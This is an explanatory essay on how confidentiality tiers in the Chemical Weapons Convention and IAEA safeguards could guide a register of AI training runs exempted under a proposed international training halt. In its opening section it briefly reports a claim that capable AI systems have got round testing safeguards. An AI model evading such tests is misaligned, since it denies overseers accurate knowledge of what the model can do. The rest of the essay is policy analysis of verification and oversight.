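# Confidentiality tiers in the chemical weapons and nuclear safeguards treaties as models for a register of exempted AI training runs

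## What is an exemption register, and why would parts of it be confidential?

An exemption register is a list of AI training runs that an international treaty would otherwise forbid but that the treaty's authorities have allowed. The treaty would be a halt, an agreement among states to stop training AI systems above a certain size, perhaps for decades, until researchers know how to build more capable ones safely. People who draft such agreements expect to permit some large runs anyway, for purposes such as medicine or safety testing. Someone would have to record these permissions, and the states bound by the treaty (the State Parties, or simply parties) would have to decide who may read the record.

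No such treaty is in force, and no such register exists. Diplomacy in late 2026 has moved toward controls on AI without reaching a limit on training. In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and for a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), from the same week, gives as one ground for alarm that capable AI systems have recently got round testing safeguards. The United States and China agreed that month to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that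 humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). Their agreement on AI does not cover training, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who described it, also wanted American laboratories to keep their lead.

Some of the pressure for limits on AI now comes from the companies that would have to obey them. By 1 December, OpenAI was calling for limits on how powerful superintelligence can become, and Anthropic wanted the pace of development tied to safety measures (Euronews, *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI*, 2026). But a cap on training is still a proposal, and Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, had to assume one in order to discuss how it might end. Any claim about an exemption register must therefore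 rest on older treaties and published drafts for now.

### Halting training by counting operations

Training is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. The total is the number of chips, times the speed of each chip in FLOP per second, times the number of seconds they run.

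Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. A run of 10²² operations would take them about a week, and a run of 10²⁴ would take about two years. To finish the bigger runs sooner, developers use thousands of chips at once, in large buildings that need a lot of power, which is why inspectors could hope to check compliance with a limit on operations.

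A training threshold is a number of computing operations (FLOP) above which a treaty forbids or restricts a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requiring approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaving smaller runs alone. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation that thinks superintelligence built by present methods could cause human extinction, and their limits are accordingly strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art when the paper was written, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times what the ban would allow. Existing models could stay in use but could receive no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. The paper describes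 all these figures as guesses.

Governments already use training compute to decide which AI systems to scrutinize, but they have not used it to ban any. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) finds this approach in the EU's AI Act, a draft Chinese law and a US executive order that the Trump administration has since revoked. Regulators care about what a model can do, but they use compute because developers often learn a model's capabilities only after training it, by which time somebody may have stolen it or put it to harmful use. Scher and colleagues would also rather limit capabilities, but they count operations instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities from its training plan.

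### Why a halt would have exceptions

Compute is a rough proxy for danger. A training run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP exceeds the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues whether it produces a general-purpose agent or a system that only reads medical scans. The treaty's technical body could therefore authorise runs above the limit, under its oversight, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its head deems safe. An exempted run is one that has received this permission. The term does not cover runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which need approval but are not banned.

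The case for exempting medicine and driving is that the benefits are large and the systems are narrow. Finke writes that most proposals for a halt include a way out of it because broad restrictions would forgo much of what AI could offer. Exemptions can recover some of those benefits earlier. They can also help persuade states to join the treaty. Scher and colleagues hope to draw in reluctant states partly by offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, which would be less attractive if the halt permitted very little.

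Safety testing is a different case because the halt depends on it. Scher and colleagues would keep the restrictions in place until alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, has years of success behind it. Researchers need models to study in the meantime. To find out what a malicious user could do with an existing model, they may also have to train it further, as that user would, and a large enough experiment would exceed the limit on further training.

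The last carve-out on the list, for other activities deemed safe, is open-ended, so the parties cannot know in advance what it will exempt. To see how officials use that discretion, they need a record of each decision.

### What an entry would hold, and the trouble with sharing it

Nobody has settled what a register would contain, but each entry would at least have to identify the host state, the company or laboratory doing the training, the purpose of the run, its maximum size in FLOP and the conditions attached to the permission. Checking an entry would require much more information. Even for ordinary monitored runs, Scher and colleagues would have the party report all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of total FLOP before work starts, and it is hard to see why an exempted run, which is larger, should require less. In arms control, a party's report on its own facilities,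 materials or activities is called a declaration.

Suppose one party declares a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a system that reads medical scans. A second party cannot tell from the declared purpose and compute whether the run is what the entry describes or a general model with some scans mixed into the data, since both could use the same chips and the same amount of electricity. To rule out a cover story, the second party wants to know about the data, the code and perhaps the finished model, and it wants to know early. Scher and colleagues hold that the creation of a superintelligence anywhere cannot be allowed to happen even once, and on that view discovering a false entry after the run has finished may be too late.

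The host also has reasons to keep parts of its entry confidential. Code and data are much of what a company has paid for, and a competitor who obtained them could skip years of work. The data may also include things that the host has no right to hand over. Scher and colleagues mention personal and health information, classified material, trade secrets and banking data protected by secrecy laws. Details of the site would help a thief or a saboteur. The government most anxious to check the entry is likely to be the host's main rival, the one the host least wants to inform.

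Scher and colleagues list the risk that verification could leak sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own proposal. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from case studies of international security agreements, including nuclear and chemical ones. It also treats the trade-off between transparency and security as something the designers of an AI agreement will have to manage.

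A fully sealed register and a fully open one both look unworkable. If the register were sealed, every exemption could be a cover for a prohibited run, and the main parties would have little trust in each other to begin with. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. If the register were fully open, companies would have a reason to declare as little as possible and governments would have a reason to stay out of the treaty. How much exposure states will accept between these two depends a good deal on how frightened they are. Finke argues that states accepted nuclear inspections, which they might otherwise have found too expensive or too intrusive, because they believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was yet worried enough about superintelligence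 to agree to a halt at all.

### Four tiers of access

The designers of a register can decide separately who may see each item in an entry. Other governments may need to know that a run exists without needing its source code, and an inspector may need to read the code without taking a copy away. Four tiers are enough to describe most of these choices.

Anyone can read information in the public tier, including journalists and independent researchers but also rival companies and states that never joined the treaty. Outsiders can catch false entries that governments have missed or preferred to ignore, but publication cannot be undone.

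Party-only information goes to the governments of all the parties and no one else. In a treaty with nearly two hundred members, some of those governments will be the host's competitors or adversaries.

Secretariat-only information stays with the secretariat, the treaty body's permanent staff, which includes the inspectors and is led by a Director-General. The other parties receive the secretariat's conclusion and have to decide whether to trust it.

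Inspectors may look at on-site-only information at the facility but may not take it away. This protects the host best. However, if a dispute breaks out a year later, the inspectors can report their conclusions but have little proof to show other governments.

A tier sets an item's scope of access, meaning which people or governments may see it. How carefully they must handle it depends on its sensitivity level, a label for how much harm disclosure would do. For example, the floor plan of a data centre might be highly sensitive and still go to every party, on condition that each keeps it in a safe. A routine staffing list might be barely sensitive and still stay with the secretariat because nobody else has a use for it. The party that supplied the information, its originator, normally controls the sensitivity label.

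### Two bodies that already do this

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have run systems of this kind for decades. They make better models than most arms control treaties because they inspect civilian industry as well as states. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, by contrast, dealt with missiles, bombers and warheads, all government property, and the two sides exchanged coordinates and site diagrams under a classified side agreement. With two parties and no companies involved, the question of who else might see this information hardly arose. Most large training runs belong to companies, perhaps five to ten by Belfield's count, and many governments would want to know about the runs. Belfield also thinks the nuclear comparison is apt because frontier training needs scarce, expensive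 and visible equipment from very few suppliers. He proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA.

The OPCW, based in The Hague, carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997 and has 193 parties. The convention bans chemical weapons but lets parties use toxic chemicals for industry, farming, medicine and research, so OPCW inspectors visit commercial plants as well as former weapons sites. Companies are not parties, so governments bind them through national law, as the United States did with an implementation act in 1998. The Conference of the States Parties, in which every party has a seat, meets at least once a year and takes the main decisions. The Executive Council, made up of 41 parties that the Conference elects for two-year terms, supervises day-to-day compliance. The Technical Secretariat, led by a Director-General, receives the declarations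 and employs the inspectors. None of these bodies has authority over AI developers. The OPCW has studied how AI might help people design chemical weapons, but, as Tech Policy Press' *The world has arms control regimes* points out, it cannot compel a private company to submit its model evaluations for outside review.

The IAEA, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. These checks are called safeguards. All member states meet each year in a General Conference, but a 35-member Board of Governors holds most of the authority over safeguards, and the Secretariat, led by a Director-General, carries out inspections. The agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. A separate treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, requires states without nuclear weapons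 to conclude a safeguards agreement with the agency. The details are in each country's agreement rather than in the treaty. If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* cites this as a precedent for leaving its own technical numbers to be fixed later. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept safeguards voluntarily, and only on civilian facilities that they offer. Two of the five are the United States and China, the countries whose training runs would matter most to an AI halt.

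## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention decide who sees a declaration?

Every year, governments bound by the Chemical Weapons Convention report to the OPCW's secretariat in The Hague on activities at chemical plants in their territory, including commercial ones. All the other parties have a right to see these declarations, but the public does not. Even if a government gives its declaration the highest of the OPCW's three secrecy labels, the other parties still have a right to see it. The label only indicates how sensitive the information is, and separate rules determine who can see it.

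Those rules begin in the treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex). They continue in a *Policy on Confidentiality* that the parties adopted in 1997, weeks after the treaty entered into force. The OPCW (2017) issued the current version of the policy.

### The treaty's own rules

The annex first limits what the OPCW may collect, which also limits what it could leak. The organisation may ask only for the minimum information it needs to do its job, and it must specify that information as precisely as possible.

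Under paragraph 2(a), a party can designate information as confidential, without giving a reason, if the information came from that party and refers to it. Information is also confidential if the Director-General judges that its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage the party concerned or the mechanisms for carrying out the treaty. This second ground covers information that a government forgot to protect, and information whose leak would hurt the treaty more than any one country.

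Greco (1991) considered both judgements essential in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, which examined a draft of the annex during the negotiations. He also noticed that the draft did not mention the companies whose plants inspectors would visit, and suggested that governments should take their wishes into account. The final annex also gives companies no say. A firm that wants its process data kept secret has to persuade its own government to designate them as confidential, and an AI laboratory would be in the same position under a register that copied this rule.

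Other governments can receive information even if it is confidential. Under paragraph 2(b) of the annex, the secretariat must routinely give the parties whatever they need to be sure that the others are complying. This includes the initial and annual declarations, which cover chemical weapons, the plants that made them and civilian industry. It also includes general reports on the results of verification and anything else that the convention says all parties should receive. Because the duty is routine, a government can read another party's declaration without accusing that party of anything.

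The secretariat sends out redacted declarations twice a year, some of them through an encrypted online system. The OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026) reports that 35 parties received redacted declarations this way in 2025. The system also made 44 deliveries of notes about transfer discrepancies, which arise when one party's declared exports do not match another's declared imports. Only 69 of the 193 parties had registered for the system by April 2026, and the rest can still receive documents on paper, so these figures do not show how many governments read each other's declarations.

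By contrast, paragraph 2(c) forbids the OPCW to release to outsiders anything it learns through the convention, with three exceptions. The Conference or the Executive Council can decide to publish general information about how the treaty is working. The party that a piece of information refers to can expressly consent to its release. The OPCW can also release classified information when the needs of the convention require it, through procedures that the Conference has approved.

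### What the three labels mean

The annex called for a classification system, which the parties set out in the policy. The system has three labels: Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected. Each label has a test based on the harm that unauthorised disclosure would do to the convention, a party, a company or government body, or a private citizen.

An item is Restricted if disclosing it would be "prejudicial" to any of them. The policy's examples include routine confidential letters between governments and the secretariat, general reports on verification, and internal working papers that are not particularly sensitive.

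Information is classified as Protected if its disclosure may cause substantial damage. This label suits inspection reports, unpublished technical information about production processes, the secretariat's plans for inspecting a specific plant, and facility agreements, which set out how inspectors will work at a particular site.

The Highly Protected tier covers items whose disclosure would cause serious damage, including to national security or commercial secrecy. Examples are samples from inspected sites, process flow diagrams, site photographs and lists of customers with the quantities each one bought.

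The policy does not quantify "substantial" or "serious" damage. It also labels an item Restricted or Highly Protected if disclosure *would* do harm, but Protected if disclosure *may* do harm. Read literally, this wording gives a small chance of substantial damage a higher label than a certainty of minor damage. Officials probably do not read it so literally, but two honest governments could easily give the same kind of document different labels.

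A label mostly governs how information is stored, tracked and copied. Secretariat employees need written authorisation for each case in which they see Highly Protected information. A senior colleague must normally give recorded consent before it is copied, and each copy is numbered. In a guide for national officials, the OPCW (2008) told governments to deliver confidential declarations by hand, at an appointment, to two members of staff, and not to use email, post, couriers or ordinary fax. The online system has since made some of these trips unnecessary. The OPCW (2023) kept its higher-risk confidential information on a computer network with no internet connection and its lower-risk information on a separate, connected network. Governments that receive OPCW documents must protect them at least as well as their own papers of comparable secrecy.

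### Why a secret document can have 192 readers

Information that the treaty requires the secretariat to circulate goes to the other 192 parties, whatever its confidentiality label. Under the OPCW's policy, "level of classification does not in itself determine the scope of access". The policy gives initial and annual declarations as examples under all three labels. A party can choose Restricted if it thinks its declaration is mildly sensitive, or Highly Protected if it thinks disclosure would be seriously damaging.

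Under the policy, access depends on need to know, the principle that people may see confidential information only if their task requires it. No official of the secretariat or member of the Executive Council is entitled to an item just because of their position, and the Director-General has the final say on who needs it. In most organisations the principle limits circulation. Here it also guarantees each party access to every item that paragraph 2(b) covers, because the policy treats the parties' duty to monitor each other's compliance as an unconditional need to know.

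Within the secretariat, each job description specifies what confidential information the job requires, and staff sign secrecy agreements. The OPCW must give a party at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about that party's territory. Staff also store plant data in a coded form that does not identify the plant, as far as effective verification allows.

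Information with a high classification may be shared with a few outsiders or with many. The OPCW sends inspection samples to designated laboratories that it has accredited to analyse them. The samples are normally Highly Protected, yet these outside laboratories can handle them under a secrecy agreement, while most governments never see them. A memo about how the secretariat makes its decisions may carry the lowest label, Restricted, and still stay internal because nobody else has a use for it.

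The grid below sorts five real kinds of item by label and by access. The labels are typical, but the originator could choose others.

| Label | Public | All parties | Secretariat only | Inspected site only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified | The OPCW's handbook on how to make declarations | | | |
| Restricted | | General report on the results of verification | | |
| Protected | | | Inspection goals for a specific plant | |
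| Highly Protected | | Annual declaration that the originator considers highly sensitive | | Process flow diagram that inspectors consult during a visit |

Four of the five items would fit on a single scale from open to secret, but the annual declaration has the strictest label and a very wide readership. The label alone also does not explain who sees the inspection goals. The secretariat keeps them to itself because the annex does not require it to circulate them, and a plant that learned them early could prepare for the visit.

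The negotiators once considered a single scale. In the late 1980s the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the convention, had a draft classification system whose four classes match the four tiers of access described earlier for an exemption register. The parties would mainly have received national totals, such as the quantity of chemicals a country produced and the number of plants operating there. The secretariat would have kept the details of individual plants but could have passed on generalised versions.

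In 1991, Greco described the four classes as levels of confidentiality and saw advantages in writing them into the annex. The negotiators left them out, and the parties later adopted labels based on the harm that disclosure could cause.

The change seems to have been an improvement, because on a single scale a more sensitive document automatically has fewer readers. A declaration about a military site may be both very sensitive and what other governments most want to check. With only one scale, officials would have to understate its sensitivity to circulate it, or keep it from the parties who need it.

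Under the OPCW's policy, a document goes to those who need to know its contents. Its classification determines how the secretariat hands it over and how recipients must protect it. Paragraph 2(h) of the final annex states that access "shall be regulated in accordance with its classification", which could mislead a reader into thinking that classification also determines who receives a document, but the policy treats this as a rule about procedure.

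### Who chooses the label, and for how long

The OPCW's guide gives the originator "ultimate authority" over the label. The secretariat, or another government that has received the document, can ask for a lower label if it has a clear operational need, but nobody may lower the label without the originator's written consent. If the originator wants the label changed, the OPCW must change it, though the Director-General may first discuss the consequences.

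When the secretariat writes a document, the author picks a provisional label and the Director-General can set the final one. However, a document that draws on a party's confidential information normally carries at least the label that the party chose. It can need a higher one because, for example, a table that combines fifty declarations may reveal a pattern that no single declaration does.

If a document arrives without a label and looks confidential, the Director-General gives it a provisional label, which need not be the highest one, and promptly consults the party that sent it. The rule is stricter during inspections. If an inspector sees or hears something sensitive that has no label, the inspector must treat it as Highly Protected, the top label, until the inspected party decides otherwise. The difference makes sense because a government has time to think before it submits a document,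 whereas a plant manager may reveal something in conversation by accident.

A label lasts indefinitely unless the party states how long it should last. The policy encourages reviews of old material, and the Director-General may ask originators from time to time to agree in writing to declassify it. If a government never answers, its documents stay classified. The same rule would work badly for AI training runs, because much of what is sensitive in a run's first month, such as the choice of chips or the schedule, may matter very little five years later, and the host would have no particular reason to review the label.

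### Declassified does not mean public

After a document's label is removed, it still needs separate approval for release, which the OPCW defines as authorised disclosure beyond the organisation and the governments of its parties. According to the OPCW's guide, the secretariat strictly controls even unclassified information from governments and does not make it public without the consent of the government that supplied it.

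The Director-General may publish only a few kinds of information without asking a higher body. These include general information about the treaty's implementation that contains nothing specific to any party, such as declaration forms or a summary of the verification programme, and facts about the organisation itself, apart from matters of security and staff privacy. The Director-General may also publish unclassified information about a particular party if that party has requested or agreed to its publication. The Executive Council or the Conference decides on requests that go further.

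The OPCW can also release confidential information to selected recipients, such as a United Nations body, without making it public. The Director-General must first confirm that the recipient can protect the information, and may attach conditions, such as requiring the recipient to return the document after a fixed period or to view it only on a screen during a meeting.

If the party concerned agrees, a partial release can go ahead without further consultation. Otherwise the Conference or the Executive Council must decide, which suggests that either body could overrule a refusal. Yet the OPCW's policy also requires the Director-General to obtain the party's written consent when preparing the proposal, and bars the party from withholding consent to avoid its treaty obligations. It is hard to tell from these rules whether the Council could release something over an objection made for any other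 reason.

### Information that stays at the plant

Much of the most sensitive material never reaches the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. The OPCW's annex allows photographs, plans and other papers that inspectors need only at one facility to stay there, locked up. Under the policy, process flow diagrams, detailed technical data and customer lists can also stay on site in most inspections. The secretariat does not give these papers an OPCW label because it does not hold them, but inspectors must protect what they learn as if it were Highly Protected.

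Dust or residue on an inspector's sleeve can also reveal what a chemical plant makes, so inspectors may have to change their clothes, clean their instruments or send equipment away under a joint seal for decontamination. If nothing else works, they leave the equipment at the site. An inspector who comes across sensitive information unrelated to the treaty must not record it or pass it on, even to the rest of the team. The inspected party receives copies of the material the team collects, and the team needs the party's consent to take away confidential material that the party has no copy of.

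A party may take whatever measures it considers necessary to protect confidentiality, provided it still meets its obligation to demonstrate compliance. Facility agreements settle many details before any dispute arises, including which areas inspectors may enter, what records they may read and where confidential papers will stay.

A member state can also demand a challenge inspection of a site in another, and the inspected state may agree to admit an observer from the state that demanded it. The observer may then see confidential information, which the observer's government becomes responsible for protecting.

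After a visit, the inspectors write a report that may contain only facts relevant to compliance. The inspected party indicates how sensitive the contents are. Under paragraph 17 of the annex, the secretariat must, if necessary, put the information into a less sensitive form before sending it to anyone other than the inspected party. A full report might include measurements that would let a competitor work out how a process runs, while the version sent to other governments might state only that the plant's activities matched its declaration, leaving them with less of the evidence for that finding.

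### Can a party hide a violation behind a label?

A government with something to hide could mark everything Highly Protected. The labelling rules would not prevent this, because the originator makes the final decision on the label and the label never has to expire. Parties do classify most of what they send through the OPCW's online system. By April 2026 it had received 2,588 documents, of which 13.8% were unclassified. A year earlier, the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2025) gave the figures as 2,338 documents and 14.8%. These figures imply that only about 11 of the 250 documents received in between were unclassified. The system is designed to carry classified files, so the classified share of all documents sent to the OPCW may well be lower, and a high share is not in itself evidence of abuse.

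The OPCW's policy addresses the worry with two rules. A party may not use confidentiality to conceal non-compliance, and it may not prevent the circulation of information that the convention requires the other parties to receive. The rule on circulation is more useful, because a ban on concealment helps only once somebody suspects concealment, while the secretariat sends out the batches of declarations twice a year regardless. Under terms introduced in 2025, the OPCW can send a party's information through the online system, at any level up to Highly Protected, even if that party has never registered for the system.

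A similar safeguard applies during inspections. The inspected party can choose the confidentiality label for what the team learns, but it cannot keep a fact out of the preliminary findings if the team has fully consulted that party and still maintains that the fact is relevant to compliance.

Governments have weaker access to information that the annex does not require the secretariat to circulate. If a government finds another party's declaration suspicious and asks the OPCW for the detailed data behind it, the Director-General, or one senior official with delegated authority, must confirm that the government needs the data. As a general rule, the party that the data concern must also agree, so the suspected party could refuse. It would still have to demonstrate its compliance, and the other government could demand a challenge inspection, but the refusal would cause some delay. That may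 be tolerable for a chemical plant, which will still be there next year, but a training run may last only a few months.

Over-classification may also discourage states from reading declarations. Highly Protected papers are inconvenient to collect, copy and store, and a small foreign ministry with few cleared staff may decide not to request them. The right to read a declaration has little effect on a violator if hardly anyone uses it.

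None of these rules can deal with an incomplete declaration. In July 2020 the Executive Council concluded that Syria had failed to declare and destroy all its chemical weapons and production facilities, after OPCW investigators had found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian forces used such weapons in Ltamenah in March 2017. According to the OPCW, the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities involved and its remaining weapons. By September 2022 Syria had taken none of the required steps, and the Conference had suspended its voting rights. Both bodies directed that their decisions be sent to the United Nations Security Council and General Assembly.

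The other parties could not have found the sites missing from Syria's declaration just by reading it. To find an omission, someone has to compare the declaration with outside evidence, such as samples, satellite images or witness accounts. Journalists and independent researchers often have such evidence, but under the OPCW's rules they do not have access to the declarations.

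## How does the IAEA decide who sees safeguards information?

Countries under nuclear safeguards report regularly to the IAEA on how much uranium and plutonium they hold, where it is and how they are using it. The reports go to the agency's Secretariat in Vienna, and other governments do not normally receive them. Once a year the Secretariat tells the member states its conclusions and publishes a short version. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can read each other's declarations, but most governments in the nuclear system have to rely on the inspectors' conclusions.

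### The rule in the agreements

The oldest provision is Article VII.F of the IAEA's 1957 Statute, included in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), a collection of the agency's basic documents. It forbids the Director General and staff, including guards, from disclosing "any industrial secret or other confidential information" that they learn through their work. This duty applies to individuals and leaves open what the agency as a whole may share with governments.

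The IAEA's safeguards agreements set out who may see safeguards information, and they usually follow one of the model texts in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The older model, INFCIRC/66, dates from the 1960s, and agreements based on it still cover particular sites and materials in India, Israel and Pakistan. Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/66 forbids the agency to publish safeguards information or pass it to any state, organisation or person, with three exceptions. The Board of Governors, and staff who need it for their duties, may receive specific information as far as the agency's safeguards work requires. The Board may publish summarised lists of the items under safeguards. It may publish more if all the states directly concerned agree.

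Most countries follow a later model, INFCIRC/153 of 1972, written for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Paragraph 5 keeps the ban and the exception for the Board and staff, but it lets the agency publish only summarised information on nuclear material, and only if the Board decides to and the states directly concerned agree. Under the older model, the Board could publish a list without asking the states on it.

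The IAEA's Board of Governors is the only group of governments with a right to any detailed safeguards information. Under the IAEA Statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced country in any region not represented among the ten. The General Conference elects another 22 for two-year terms. The countries with the strongest nuclear industries therefore always have seats, and they are also best able to profit from other countries' technical secrets. A board for AI exemptions chosen in the same way would always include the leading AI powers.

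For most purposes the Board does not need the raw reports, because the Secretariat does the analysis. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) describes how a team of staff for each country compares its reports with inspection results, satellite images, trade data and scientific papers, and how other staff then review the team's evaluation. The team may also use information that one government volunteers about another, such as a suspicious attempt to buy equipment. The agency described such information as a very small part of what it receives, and found some of it not credible. Governments would probably volunteer less if the agency had to circulate it to every member, including the country concerned.

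### Information that stays in the country

Paragraph 8 of the 1972 model limits the agency to the minimum information it needs. If a state asks, inspectors must examine especially sensitive design documents on its premises. The state does not have to send these documents to the agency as long as they remain available for further examination.

That condition lets inspectors go back to the evidence if a dispute arises, but only while the state lets them in. Iran's agreement contains the same provision. In June 2026, Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog says it has been unable to inspect Iranian facilities* (2026) reported that the agency could not inspect the Iranian sites affected by the 2025 war. If Iran had kept design documents at one of those sites under this provision, inspectors could not consult them now.

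Governments can ask for similar protection during visits under the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access to places and information. The protocol allows "managed access", in which the state and the agency agree on arrangements that protect commercial secrets or keep weapons-related knowledge from spreading, such as covering a display. In *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010) traced how the parties reached this text. By their reading, the state alone decides what is commercially sensitive, but the agency alone decides which checks it needs, and a claim of sensitivity cannot stop those checks. The negotiators left out "classified" information as a separate ground because they thought the term too vague.

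A company that wants its safeguards information protected has to go through its government, as a chemical firm does under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires the operator to identify the document and give its reasons. The NRC then weighs the operator's competitive position against the country's promise to cooperate with the IAEA. An AI laboratory might want its government to adopt a similar procedure.

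### A confidentiality regime that is itself hard to read

The Additional Protocol, which states were negotiating in 1996, would give the IAEA much more information, including a map of each nuclear site with a description of every building, ten-year plans for the nuclear industry, and details of research that used no nuclear material. Yet the Secretariat's first two drafts had no article on confidentiality, according to Rosenthal and colleagues, and its third had one sentence. Japan objected that the Chemical Weapons Convention had a whole annex on the subject. The Secretariat accepted that the article should be more detailed but wanted to keep the practical measures out of the protocol because they would need constant updating.

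Article 15 of the Model Additional Protocol requires the IAEA to maintain "a stringent regime" against disclosure. The regime must cover how staff handle confidential information, the conditions of their employment, and what happens after an actual or alleged breach. The Board of Governors must approve the regime and review it periodically. The remaining details are in separate Board papers, which the Board can revise without renegotiating more than a hundred protocols.

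The two papers that set out the confidentiality regime, GOV/2897 and GOV/2959, do not appear to be public. Much of what outsiders know about them comes from a complaint by Iran, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). According to Iran, the Board endorsed the first paper in March 1997 and adopted the second after experts discussed a draft that November. A state may ask the agency to label a document "safeguards confidential", and the agency may not declassify it without that state's consent. Iran was arguing for more secrecy and chose quotations that supported its case, but it cited paragraph numbers that other member states could check.

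If Iran's account is right, the originator has much the same control over a label as under the OPCW's policy. The IAEA presumably has more than one level of confidentiality, because its 2014 document mentions extra protection for rooms that hold "highly confidential" information. But the definitions of the levels aren't public, so outsiders can't compare them with the OPCW's tests of harm. Nor can they tell how long a label lasts if nobody reviews it. The 2014 document was a restricted Board paper, which outsiders can read because a blog on arms control law posted it.

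The IAEA reported in 2014 that staff could open a safeguards file only if their safeguards duties required it. It also reported that it kept safeguards data on a network separate from its ordinary one, logged all activity on its systems and encrypted portable devices. All employees sign a confidentiality undertaking before seeing any agency information and another when they leave, and the obligation continues afterwards. A state can also object to a particular inspector, but if it keeps refusing candidates, the Director General can take the matter to the Board.

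### From inspection results to a public sentence

The inspected state learns the most. Its plants are divided into material balance areas, where operators can measure everything that enters and leaves. For each area, the agency calculates the "material unaccounted for", which is the amount the records show minus the amount a physical count finds. If the records show 500 kg and the count finds 499.2 kg, 0.8 kg is unaccounted for, which may be well within the measurement error. The agency reports its conclusion for each area to the state. Under the Additional Protocol, it must also tell the state about its other checks within 60 days of carrying them out, and about the answers to any questions it raised within 30 days of establishing those answers.

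The Board gets the annual Safeguards Implementation Report, which has restricted distribution. It covers problems inspectors met during the year and matters such as the agency's talks with countries that plan nuclear-powered submarines. The public gets a small part of it. In June 2026, Australia asked the Board to publish only the Safeguards Statement for 2025, its background section and the summary, according to *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026), from the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna.

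The Safeguards Statement groups countries and gives a conclusion for each group. The statement for 2024 covered 190 states and more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, according to Nuclear Engineering International. For 75 states the agency concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". For another 92 it concluded only that *declared* nuclear material had done so, which means that it has not ruled out a hidden programme. Some of these 92 states have no Additional Protocol, and for the rest the agency had not finished its evaluation. It drew no conclusion about 15 states with an outdated version of the simplified arrangement for countries that have little or no nuclear material. The other eight states, which had only partial safeguards, were the five recognised nuclear powers plus India, Israel and Pakistan.

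A reader can find out which group a country belongs to but not much about why, and the restricted report does not fully explain it either. Rosenthal and colleagues found that the annual reports described the results of the Additional Protocol in general terms, without results for individual states. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, similarly criticized the report for no longer showing whether inspectors had met their minimum targets for each facility and state (FDD 2017). Governments could read about problems in the field without being able to tell whether those problems weakened the conclusion.

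Even the summaries that the IAEA may publish can hide important differences. Iran says that the detailed arrangements under its agreement allow the agency to publish a list of facilities, and amounts of nuclear material in "effective kilograms". For enriched uranium, this is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 90 kilograms enriched to 20% (90 × 0.2²) and 10 kilograms enriched to 60% (10 × 0.6²) both count as 3.6 effective kilograms. Both batches are classed as highly enriched, but the smaller one is much closer to weapons-grade. Similarly, if an AI register published only each country's total exempted computation, readers could not tell one very large run from twenty modest ones.

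### States under suspicion

When the agency has serious questions about a country, the Director General sends the Board separate reports on that country, which can be far more detailed than the annual report. Iran complained to the IAEA in 2021 that such reports gave quantities of its nuclear material in grams and described how its facilities were built and operated.

The readers are also more numerous than paragraph 5 suggests. The agency distributes Board papers on a website called GovAtom, which is on its ordinary network. Iran claimed that more than 1,000 users from all the member states could open the reports there, including diplomats who had left their posts, and asked for access to be limited to the 35 Board members. The exact number may be open to dispute, but the practice of circulating reports beyond the Board is not in much doubt. The report on Iran that Dawn described in 2026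 had gone to the member states, and the Associated Press had seen it too. (Leaks of restricted reports have a long history at the IAEA.)

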